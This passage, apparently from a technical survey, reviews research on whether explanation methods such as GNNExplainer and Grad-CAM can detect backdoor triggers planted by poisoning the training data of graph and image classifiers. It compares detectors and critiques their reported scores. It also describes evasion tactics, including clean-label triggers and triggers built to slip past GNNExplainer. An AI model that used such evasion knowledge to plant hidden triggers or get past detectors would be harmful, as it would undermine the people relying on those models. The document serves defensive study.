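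Suppose the explanation has six edges, and we want to guarantee that at least two of them remain. For fewer than two to remain, at least five outside edges would have to enter the top six and push out one of the two strongest original edges. If the second-strongest original edge has 40 votes and the fifth-strongest outside edge has 27, the lead of 13 votes is safe against six edits. The outside edges must include any that the edits could add. The prediction must also stay the same. If it wins by 52 votes to 18, it is safe against 16 edits, so the explanation and prediction are together certified against six, the smaller of the two limits. The certificate also assumes that the edits don't delete the explanatory edges, because a deleted edge can't appear in the new explanation.

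On the graphs with planted houses, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two true edges would remain highlighted after an average of 6.2 edge changes, which is a large number for graphs with only about 16 edges each. But the guarantee allows most of the highlight to change, since a house has six edges according to the paper's dataset table, or five according to its text. The guarantee also covers fewer than 6.2 changes on some graphs, and it covers fewer changes when more true edges must remain highlighted.

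XGNNCert runs the explainer up to $T$ times (70 by default), and its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The test graphs had between 10 and 22 nodes on average. A network of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, so the 70 subgraphs would contain about 10 million filler edges. The method needs these edges, because without them the share of correct edges on the house graphs fell from 72.5 to 5.3 per cent and the certificates fell to zero.

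The method loses some accuracy in the reported results, although Li and colleagues say that it maintains the accuracy of explanations and predictions. With PGExplainer and 70 subgraphs, the share of correct edges fell only from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent on the house graphs, but from 53.1 to 37.3 per cent on the fluoride-carbonyl molecules. The GNN also needs training on the artificial subgraphs. Without that training, it misclassified between 35 and 65 per cent of them when the method used 30 subgraphs. A bank would therefore have to replace its detector with a voting system, and the certified explanation would describe that system instead of the detector that raised the original alarm.

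The method currently handles only predictions about whole graphs, and renumbering the nodes can change the result. It accepts any explainer that scores edges, but an unchanged subgraph must produce the same votes each time. Li and colleagues therefore used three methods more stable than GNNExplainer, which they left out. They didn't test SHAP or Grad-CAM.

The certificate covers edits made to the graph under investigation after training. If someone has poisoned the training data, the votes come from the poisoned model, and its explanations can be as stable as a clean model's.

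## Trials of explanations as detectors of poisoned training graphs

An explanation of a poisoned model's prediction for one network can be stable and accurate without showing any sign of an attack. Some researchers have therefore looked for differences between the explanations of poisoned and clean graphs. They assume that a backdoored prediction depends on one small subgraph, the trigger, while an ordinary prediction depends on many parts of the graph. This is plausible when the attacker changes labels. If a laundering network is falsely labeled "legitimate", the trigger is the only consistent evidence for that label, so the model is likely to learn to rely on it.

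Subtracting fidelity− from fidelity+ gives a score that is high when the output drops sharply without the highlighted subgraph and changes little when only that subgraph is kept. The next table applies the score to invented outputs of the bank's classifier, where each number is the probability of "legitimate".

| Training network | Whole network | Without highlight | Highlight only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
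| Poisoned, label changed | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Clean, many regular payments | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Clean, one decisive salary | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Clean-label, trigger and many payments | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The score separates the first two networks, as intended. But the salary network also gets a high score, because a clean prediction can also depend on one small subgraph. Something similar could happen with molecules that a model recognises as mutagenic by a single NO₂ group. In the last row, the regular payments are enough for the correct label, so the explainer highlights them and misses the trigger. How useful a detector is depends on how often real data resemble the last two rows.

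### Screening graphs by how concentrated the evidence is

Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, introduced this difference as the explainability score. Their defence screens the graphs that a trained and possibly backdoored model receives, so it looks for triggers in incoming cases and not in the training set. It works in four steps:

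1. Score every edge of the graph with integrated gradients.
2. Highlight the top-ranked edges and compute the explainability score.
3. Compare it with the highest score in a small set of graphs known to be clean.
4. If the new score is higher, delete the highlighted edges and classify the rest of the graph.

In the second step, the defender must decide how many edges to highlight without knowing the size of the trigger. Jiang and Li estimate it from the spread of the edge scores. They divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, keep the result between 0 and 1, and use it as the share of edges to leave out. If four of a graph's 20 edges score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2, the ratio is 0.75 and the method highlights the top five edges. If twelve score 0.8 instead, the ratio falls to about 0.53 and the method highlights nine or ten.

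The threshold in the third step keeps false alarms low. With 50 clean reference graphs, a new clean graph from the same source has only about a 2 per cent chance of scoring higher than all of them. However, a single odd reference graph, like the one with the decisive salary, can raise the threshold so far that most triggers go undetected.

Jiang and Li tested the defence on two sets of molecules and on Bitcoin transactions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of graphs with a trigger that receive the attacker's label. In one setting on the MUTAG molecules, with 5 per cent of the training graphs poisoned, this rate fell from 77 to 5 per cent with the defence. In one setting on the AIDS molecules, accuracy on clean graphs was four percentage points lower with the defence.

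These results measure detection and deletion together. Jiang and Li point out that a clean graph often keeps its label after losing a few edges, because other evidence remains. Accuracy can therefore stay high even if the defence flags many clean graphs. Those false flags matter little to a bank that wants correct classifications, but they mislead an investigator who treats each flag as a sign of tampering.

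Most of the triggered graphs that the defence missed were sparse. In a sparse graph nearly every edge matters, so a trigger stands out less. This could be a problem for banks, because a customer's network has the fewest links a connected network can have when every transfer goes to or from the customer.

Model size also matters. In a model with 4,611 parameters, attack success was still low when accuracy on clean graphs peaked, whereas in one with 27,973 parameters the two rose almost together. An explainer can't reveal a trigger that the model hasn't learned. A bank that checks its data with a small model could therefore find nothing, and then train a larger model that learns the backdoor.

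### Loss on an extracted subgraph

XGBD, a detector by Guan and colleagues, examines the training graphs themselves. The idea came from image classifiers, which tend to fit poisoned examples early in training, so that the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the recorded label, falls faster on those examples than on clean ones. On graphs the difference was too small to be much use. Guan and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training graphs and, after one pass through the data, selected the tenth with the lowest loss. Only 29 per cent of the selected graphs were poisoned in one dataset and 38 per cent in another, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random selection.

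XGBD tries to widen the gap by computing the loss on an explanation instead of the whole graph:

1. Train a helper model on the suspect data with the modified loss $(\ell - 0.5)^2$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. This holds most graphs near $\ell = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the recorded label. Guan and colleagues expect the loss on poisoned graphs to fall further anyway, because they are easier to learn.
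2. Use SubgraphX to extract a small connected subgraph from each training graph.
3. Add the direct neighbours of that subgraph, in case the extraction missed part of the trigger.
4. Compute the ordinary loss on the extracted piece alone, and flag the graph if the loss is 0.00001 or less. The piece must then give the recorded label a probability of at least 0.99999.

The trial used 188 MUTAG molecules, 2,000 AIDS molecules and 600 protein structures from the ENZYMES dataset, with 10 per cent of the training graphs poisoned. All three attacks changed labels. One used random triggers, one used learned triggers, and one placed triggers where an explainer found the most important nodes. The next table gives the range of AUC across the attacks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned graph is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The second-to-last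 column is for a method that uses only the training loss, and the last is for the explainability score.

| Dataset | XGBD accuracy (%) | XGBD AUC | Training-loss AUC | Explainability-score AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 92–98 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.61–0.66 |
| AIDS | 93–96 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.60–0.63 |
| ENZYMES | 93–96 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.54–0.63 |

The accuracy figures are misleadingly high because 90 per cent of the graphs are clean, so a detector that never flags anything is 90 per cent accurate. The explainability score reached 92 per cent accuracy in one test on ENZYMES, although its AUC was only 0.63. At that accuracy, it would make 80 errors per 1,000 graphs, compared with 100 for a detector that flags nothing.

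Measured by AUC, XGBD was clearly useful on MUTAG and ENZYMES, but on AIDS the method without explanations did at least as well against all three attacks.

Guan and colleagues also added XGBD's components one at a time. The training loss alone had an AUC of 0.81. Computing the loss on the extracted subgraph raised the AUC to 0.92, adding the neighbours to 0.93, and modifying the training loss to 0.94. Most of the gain came from the explanation. The last two steps are too small to interpret, because the final AUC has a standard deviation of 0.08. That AUC matches the result for random triggers on MUTAG, where fewer than 20 graphs were poisoned.

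The subgraph size limits and the loss threshold may have helped XGBD. The triggers had about a fifth as many nodes as an average graph, or roughly 3.6 nodes for MUTAG, 3.1 for AIDS and 6.5 for ENZYMES. The limits for the extracted subgraphs were four, four and six nodes, close to the trigger sizes, which a real defender wouldn't know. However, the method also performed well on MUTAG with triggers of up to 40 per cent of the graph. Guan and colleagues chose a low threshold because the losses on poisoned subgraphs were close to zero, which a defender can't observe without knowing which graphs are poisoned. Any threshold below 0.01 worked about as well, but they leave choosing it automatically to future work.

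One of the trial's plots shows every poisoned subgraph with a loss below 0.005 and over 99 per cent of the clean ones above it. This separation would give an AUC of at least 0.99, higher than any average in the trial, so the plot must show a favourable case.

The computing time depends mostly on the explainer. SubgraphX took between 23 and 88 seconds per graph, GNNExplainer about six seconds and PGExplainer about one. At the speeds measured on MUTAG, checking 100,000 customer networks one after another would take a month with SubgraphX and a little over a day with PGExplainer. PGExplainer's AUC was nearly as high as SubgraphX's on average, so it would probably be the better choice for a large dataset.

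The poor results for the explainability score don't show whether the original defence works. Guan and colleagues applied the score to training graphs instead of incoming ones, and they computed it with GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li describe using integrated gradients.

### Seven metrics from one explainer

Guan and colleagues show several MUTAG examples in which the extracted subgraph closely matches the trigger. In *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) found that GNNExplainer's subgraphs matched the trigger less well. In a MUTAG example, GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges, and its node mask contained only trigger nodes. In a protein example, it mixed parts of the trigger with parts of the original graph, and in a citation example, it kept all the trigger nodes but dropped most of the trigger edges. PGExplainer and an explainer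 from the Captum software library were similarly inconsistent. Downer and colleagues concluded that explanatory subgraphs alone aren't reliable enough to detect poisoned graphs.

They therefore use seven metrics, most of which come from running GNNExplainer on each training graph.

| Metric | What it measures | Expected value in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability on the highlighted subgraph alone | Higher |
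| Explainability score | Fidelity+ minus fidelity− | Higher |
| Connectivity | Number of links among the highlighted nodes, per node | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | Variation in the number of links per node within the highlight | Higher |
| Degree variance | The same variation in the whole graph | Higher |
| Elbow | Step at which GNNExplainer's own loss falls most steeply | Earlier |
| Curvature | How far that loss has fallen by then | Larger |

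Calculating the degree variance of the whole graph does not require an explanation. A bank could do it almost instantly for every network before deciding whether to run an explainer.

The elbow and the curvature describe how quickly GNNExplainer converges. Downer and colleagues expected it to converge faster when one strong pattern dominates, but found that small triggers had the opposite effect. For these two metrics, they therefore measure how far a graph is from the average clean graph. When exactly two metrics exceeded their thresholds for a random trigger, the elbow and the curvature together made up 39 per cent of the positive metrics. Neither metric points to any node, so a flag based on them may correctly identify a poisoned graph without showing which accounts the attacker planted.

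Downer and colleagues set each metric's threshold using 50 graphs known to be clean. For a metric that should be higher in poisoned graphs, the threshold is the value that a quarter of the clean graphs exceed. The detector flags a training graph if enough metrics pass their thresholds, and Downer and colleagues recommend requiring two. Using only 20 clean graphs made little difference in a test with random triggers.

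Even 20 unpoisoned graphs may be hard to find if someone has tampered with the data. Checking labels by hand wouldn't reveal clean-label poisoning, so the bank would need graphs from before the attacker had access or from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

Downer and colleagues tested about 1,800 attack configurations on six datasets, with 20 per cent of the training data poisoned. They report F1, a score that combines precision, the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned graphs that the detector flags:

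$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When detection required two metrics, the average F1 was between 0.71 and 0.80, depending on the attack. The explainability score alone reached 0.29 to 0.62, and XGBD reached 0.19 to 0.74. The seven metrics together had the highest average F1 for every attack.

One attack targeted GNNExplainer by training a small neural network to add trigger edges, one at a time, that GNNExplainer would give low weights. The average detection F1 was 0.72 for this attack and 0.79 for random triggers. Evading GNNExplainer therefore helped the attacker only moderately, perhaps because a trigger that changes the model's prediction also affects other metrics.

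### Checking the class mix behind the F1 scores

The F1 scores don't fit the stated design. Suppose a training set has 1,000 graphs, 200 of them poisoned, and the detector flags a graph if it crosses the threshold on any one metric. Each threshold wrongly flags about a quarter of the clean graphs, so the detector flags at least 200 of the 800 clean ones. Even if it finds all 200 poisoned graphs, its precision is at most 50 per cent and its F1 at most 0.67. The real limit should be lower, because any of the seven metrics can wrongly flag a clean graph.

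Downer and colleagues nevertheless report average F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.83 with one metric. In another experiment they poisoned only 10 per cent of the training data, so by the same calculation F1 couldn't exceed 0.47, but the reported averages were still 0.70 to 0.82.

The most likely explanation is that the graphs used to compute F1 contained a much larger share of poisoned ones. When all seven metrics have to agree, the detector flags almost nothing, so its accuracy is close to the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 53 per cent for random triggers and 13 per cent for clean-label ones, which suggests that about 47 and 87 per cent of the graphs were poisoned. Downer and colleagues don't state the proportions of clean and poisoned graphs, so this is an inference.

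When a large share of the graphs are poisoned, a detector can get a high F1 by flagging every graph. Its recall is perfect, and its precision equals the poisoned share. The last column of the next table gives this detector's estimated F1, based on the inferred poisoned shares.

| Attack | Seven metrics, two required | Explainability score | XGBD | Flagging everything (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
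| Random trigger | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Random trigger on unimportant nodes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Edge changes tailored to each graph | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Trigger that avoids GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Common small pattern | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Clean-label random trigger | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The seven metrics appear to do better than this trivial detector against the first four attacks. They do much worse against clean-label triggers, so an F1 of 0.78 is not evidence that they can find such triggers. Downer and colleagues also tested a looser detector, which set the thresholds at the median of the clean graphs and required only one metric to cross its threshold. That detector would flag nearly everything, and its F1 for clean-label triggers rose to 0.93, which matches the estimate.

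### False alarms when poisoning is rare

The ratio of poisoned to clean graphs matters even more in practice than in a benchmark. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of poisoned graphs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. The table shows the results for a training set of 10,000 graphs.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned graphs flagged | Clean graphs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
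| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but at 1 per cent poisoning, eleven out of twelve flagged graphs are clean. For half of the flags to be correct at that rate, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of clean graphs. Thresholds that a quarter of clean graphs exceed are far too loose. Setting the threshold at the maximum over more than a hundred clean graphs, as Jiang and Li's method does, would come close, but it would miss more of the poisoned graphs.

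A poisoning rate as low as 1 per cent is realistic. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, tested four attacks on a citation network with about 135,000 training nodes. The attacker attached triggers to 565 of these nodes, or 0.4 per cent, and three of the attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the test nodes that carried a trigger.

A flag can still be useful at such rates. In the last row of the table, a flagged graph is about eight times as likely to be poisoned as a graph picked at random, so a team with time to inspect some of the data should begin with the flagged graphs. But it shouldn't conclude from a flag alone that someone altered a particular graph.

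*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) tested four clean-label attacks on a citation network and found that their triggers often rank low in explanations. This result, the fourth case in this section's first table, undermines the assumption that all three detectors share. Jiang and Li tested only attacks that change labels, as did Guan and colleagues, and the clean-label scores of Downer and colleagues are hard to interpret. The evidence for these detectors is therefore weakest for clean-label poisoning, which a check of labels would also miss.

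These trials cover integrated gradients, SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but again not Grad-CAM. A node's Grad-CAM score also reflects its neighbours, so Grad-CAM might help to flag a poisoned graph and still highlight nodes that are next to the trigger but not part of it.

### Defences that need no explanation

Several recent defences look for unusual nodes without running a separate explainer. Most deal with one large graph, in which the attacker attaches trigger nodes to selected victim nodes and usually changes the victims' labels. For this reason, Yang, Tang and colleagues left defences for whole-graph classification out of their comparison, so their results can't show whether defences without a separate explainer are better than XGBD or the seven metrics.

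Their defence, PRAETORIAN, gives each node two scores. The first measures how well a trained autoencoder reconstructs a node's hidden features from the rest of the graph. Trigger nodes tend to follow a repeated pattern, so the autoencoder reconstructs them unusually well. The second score, a simple form of attribution though it uses no explainer, measures how much the predictions for a node's direct neighbours change when PRAETORIAN hides that node's features.

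PRAETORIAN combines the scores, ranks the nodes and looks for a clear gap in the ranking. If it finds none, it flags nothing. Across four attacks on four networks, 99 per cent of the nodes it flagged were trigger nodes, and it found 91 per cent of all trigger nodes. The average attack success rate fell from 85 to 0.6 per cent.

On the large citation network, the attribution-like score found 89 per cent of the triggers from one attack but none from the other three. Dense triggers can still work after losing one node because their nodes are redundant, just as removing one of two redundant accounts leaves a detector's output unchanged. The reconstruction score found most of the triggers from those three attacks but none from the first, so the two scores complement each other.

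When Yang, Tang and colleagues deleted the detected nodes and retrained the model, the average attack success rate was still 66 per cent. Their full defence also trains the new model not to give the detected nodes the attacker's label. Removing a few confirmed triggers may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

Clean-label attacks with a single trigger node were harder to detect. In one such attack, with ten victims in a small citation network, PRAETORIAN found only 26 per cent of the triggers, although the attack's success rate still fell from 54 to 18 per cent. With 160 victims, it found about 90 per cent. An attacker can therefore partly avoid detection by altering less data, but this makes the attack less effective.

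*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains why some earlier defences miss clean-label triggers. Methods such as DMGNN look for nodes or edges whose removal changes the predicted label. A clean-label victim already belongs to the target class, so removing the trigger may leave its predicted label unchanged. The paper's defence, MAD, instead looks for anomalies in the node features, the vectors inside the model and the predicted probabilities. The paper reports considerably lower attack success with MAD than with earlier defences, with a slight loss of accuracy on clean nodes.

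*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses reconstruction, but its method, CoGBD, treats nodes as suspicious when they are hard to reconstruct, whereas PRAETORIAN does so when they are easy to reconstruct. Both papers report attack success close to zero against three of the same attacks. The two ideas may be compatible because the models learn different things. Trigger nodes can be easy to predict from one another and still look unlike an average neighbourhood, and CoGBD measures that difference.

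CoGBD can also handle attacks that change only a victim's features and add no nodes or links. In one such attack on the large citation network, it found all 565 victims and reduced attack success to zero. By default, however, it flags the 3 per cent of nodes with the highest reconstruction errors, which is about 4,060 nodes in that network. Roughly 3,500 of them, or 86 per cent, must have been clean, so a flag is weak evidence that a particular node was tampered with. These false positives do little harm to the defence, which reduces the influence of suspicious nodes according to their error, and accuracy on clean nodes stayed high.

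The reported success rates also need independent confirmation. Both papers tested an earlier defence, RIGBD, which removes random links and looks for nodes whose predictions change a lot. The next table gives the attack success rates under RIGBD for the six combinations in which both papers used three-node triggers and the same number of victims. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are attacks that learn their triggers, and Flickr is a network of photographs.

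| Attack and network | PRAETORIAN paper (%) | CoGBD paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GTA, citations | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| GTA, Flickr | 44.7 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, citations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA, citations | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 85.7 | 9.8 |

For four of the six combinations, the two papers disagree about whether RIGBD works well. Differences in the attack settings, the tuning of RIGBD or the software could explain this. Pan and colleagues and Yang, Tang and colleagues each report almost complete success for their own method, but results for PRAETORIAN or CoGBD could differ as much as those for RIGBD when someone else tests them.

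## Experiments with images and human investigators

The trials on poisoned graphs tested automatic detectors, not human investigators, and left out Grad-CAM. Experiments with images partly cover both. Researchers plant a visible defect in an image classifier, such as a backdoor that a sticker activates, and check whether an attribution method highlights it. Some also show people the highlights and ask them to judge the model. The methods are largely the ones used on graphs, and the experimenters know the right answer because they chose which pixels to alter. The experiments described here date from 2018 to 2023.

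### Finding and removing a patch

Early defences used Grad-CAM to locate triggers in incoming images. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for small patches that make a classifier give the attacker's answer on almost any image. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep every area that scores at least 15 per cent of the maximum.
2. Subtract areas that also support other classes. In a face classifier, for example, the map may cover both the trigger and the face.
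3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many now get the same prediction.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto those images and record the model's confidence. A sharp fall suggests that the region changes predictions merely by covering things up.

SentiNet reports an attack if pasting the region changes many predictions while pasting the noise does little harm, compared with regions from clean images. Grad-CAM only selects the region, and it selects one in clean images too, just as every network has a top-ranked node. The pasting experiment is therefore needed to determine whether anything is wrong.

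SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face classifier whose weights an attacker had modified. In the only test with poisoned training data, a yellow flower on a stop sign made the model classify the sign as a warning sign. SentiNet detected 85 per cent of these attacks and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of the clean signs. Chou and colleagues suggest that it did worse here because this model's heat-maps, with only 12 by 12 cells, were so coarse that the extracted regions included unrelated parts of the image.

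*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cuts the most influential region out of every image, fills the hole with a model trained to reconstruct missing parts, and classifies the repaired image. On four datasets, this reduced attack success from 100 per cent to 0.25 per cent or less. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, whereas cutting without filling could reduce it by about 10 per cent. But Februus processes every image the same way, without detecting attacks, so it doesn't show an investigator which images were tampered with.

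Both defences worked under favourable conditions. The triggers were compact, and most were effective on almost any image. Doan and colleagues also changed the labels of the poisoned training images, which encourages a model to rely on the trigger, as it does with graphs. When they built a backdoor meant to work only on the faces of 50 of the 170 people in a dataset, Februus reduced attack success from 98 to 15 per cent, a much weaker result. Chou and colleagues write that scattered triggers and patches made for one specific image could cause problems for SentiNet, and they found that very large patches could evade it.

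Under these conditions, however, Grad-CAM was hard to evade. Chou and colleagues tried to design patches that changed the prediction without showing up in the heat-map. Even with the best balance between these aims, only about 10 per cent of attempts achieved both. A small patch that has to override the rest of the picture apparently needs a strong effect on the model, which Grad-CAM can detect.

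### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared attribution methods with a trivial baseline. They planted four patch triggers (a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry), altering about one in 3,000 training images for each. The triggers succeeded 92 to 98 per cent of the time. They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained a patch and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each attribution map and the patch's true location.

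The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the model. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, beat it consistently. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, including plain gradients, LIME and a method that samples Shapley values. Integrated gradients, kernel SHAP and Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, did not. Since kernel SHAP also estimates Shapley values, its worse result may come from sampling error or different settings.

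Pixel correlation is a strict measure. Each patch covered about 8 per cent of the picture. If a map highlighted a tenth of the patch's pixels and nothing else, its correlation with the true location would be only 0.30, although an investigator would find the patch immediately. This may partly explain why the results look so much worse than those of SentiNet and Februus, which need only a rough region. Casper and colleagues also didn't test plain Grad-CAM.

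The comparison with the edge detector is still informative, because both had to meet the same standard. If a map is no better than an edge map, it may reflect the picture more than the model. The model-randomisation test addresses the same concern.

An equally simple baseline for graphs would rank nodes by their number of links. In the earlier laundering example, each of the attacker's four accounts has at least three links. If all ordinary transfers go to or from the customer, the remaining accounts, apart from the customer's, have only one link each. Counting links would then find the trigger without a model or an explainer. A trial that omits this comparison could credit an explainer with finding something already obvious in the data.

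### Known and unknown signals

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested post hoc explanations both when an investigator already suspects a particular pattern and when they have no idea what to look for. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that has nothing to do with the real task. In one experiment, the researchers created one by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group, and trained a model to estimate age groups.

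The labels stayed correct, so the set-up resembles clean-label poisoning, although an attacker would normally alter far fewer examples. To check whether a model relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to X-rays that the model had assigned to other age groups. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85 per cent switched to the tagged group, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

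The next table compares heat-maps for the hand X-rays on a scale of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it computes the gradients.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
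|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, reliant model, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, normal model, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged X-ray, reliant model against normal model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blurred X-ray, reliant model, against the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model didn't. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Adding the tag to other images, as in the check for reliance, is a more direct test. For the blur, the maps were poor even though the experimenters knew what to look for.

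The comparison of untagged X-rays represents an investigator who doesn't know about the tag and has no image containing it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. The results clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly differed between the two models. The other three methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the models.

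*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a more favourable view. It also compares explanations from models with and without a spurious signal, and its subtitle proposes that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. But an investigator rarely has a clean version of the suspect model. Retraining alone can also change explanations, so a difference needn't indicate a defect. Even if a difference raises suspicion, an explanation map of an X-ray without the tag can't highlight the tag.

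### How people used the heat-maps

A heat-map can highlight a defect without leading anyone to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), a classifier learned to tell birds from dogs using photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, it labelled 97 per cent of them as the animal that had appeared there in training. By one of the paper's two measures, the results of all 15 attribution methods closely matched the pattern expected from a model that relies on the background.

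The paper also reports a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat-maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The heat-maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The median ratings for these three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was normal, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the background model's heat-maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

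Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they relied overwhelmingly on its visibly wrong predictions rather than the heat-maps. The maps might not have helped much anyway. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with a false one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a heat-map may not reveal that someone has changed a label.

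A backdoor gives investigators no such clue on ordinary inputs. Many people can also recognise a dog breed, but investigators usually can't tell whether a customer is a launderer by looking at a transaction network. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on predictions in tasks they know nothing about.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also got SmoothGrad maps, influential training examples or a concept test. A concept test measures how strongly a class score depends on a feature that the user specifies with example images, such as pictures with hospital tags. The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

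| Information shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw the heat-maps gave the spurious model a median of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a warning didn't lower the median further. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the model. One likely reason is that the concept test directly measures whether the model depends on the suspected signal, whereas people using a heat-map have to work that out themselves.

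Casper and colleagues ran a larger survey, with 1,000 people, but it didn't use attributions. Participants saw artificial images designed to make the model predict the attacker's class and had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and even with the best individual tools, participants answered correctly less than half the time. No tool worked reliably for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, for instance by giving it the texture of elephant skin.

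### From patches to subgraphs

The image results serve mainly as a warning for work on graphs. If a gradient method can highlight a hospital tag that the model doesn't use, it could also highlight a group of accounts that a fraud detector doesn't use. The error rates can't be applied to graphs because they depend on the model and the data. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that their 2022 results may not apply beyond images.

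SentiNet's pasting experiment could be adapted to graphs. Suppose an explainer highlights four mutually linked accounts in a network that a bank's classifier labels legitimate. The bank inserts the same pattern into 100 known laundering networks, and the classifier now labels 90 of them legitimate. As a control, the bank inserts four accounts with the same features but different links, and only five networks are relabeled. This would be good evidence that the pattern itself strongly affects the classifier.

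The experiment would still have two problems. The bank has to decide how to attach the accounts, and an unnatural attachment could itself change the output. A harmless pattern, like the decisive salary in the previous section, might also change many predictions, whereas adding a small part of an ordinary photograph to another picture rarely changes the prediction.

Graph triggers also needn't be compact. Some of the attacks in the previous section tailored edge changes to each graph or altered only node features. These changes may be more like a blurred background than a sticker, and the blur was the signal that attributions located worst. Februus's repair step would also be hard to copy for graphs, because the remaining transfers in a network may give little evidence of what a deleted account did, whereas the rest of a stop sign shows fairly well what belongs under a sticker.

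People would probably find a highlighted subgraph harder to interpret than a highlighted image patch. A smiley emoji on a photograph of a wolf is obviously out of place, but four accounts that send money to one another could belong to a family business. A graph also has no fixed appearance, since software can draw the same four accounts side by side or in opposite corners of the screen.

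## Tracing a suspicious prediction back to training examples

SHAP and Grad-CAM attribute one output of a trained model to the parts of one input, whereas a claim of poisoning means that the model would behave differently if it had been trained without certain examples. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, noting that explainers such as GNNExplainer hold the model's parameters fixed, while a training example changes them.

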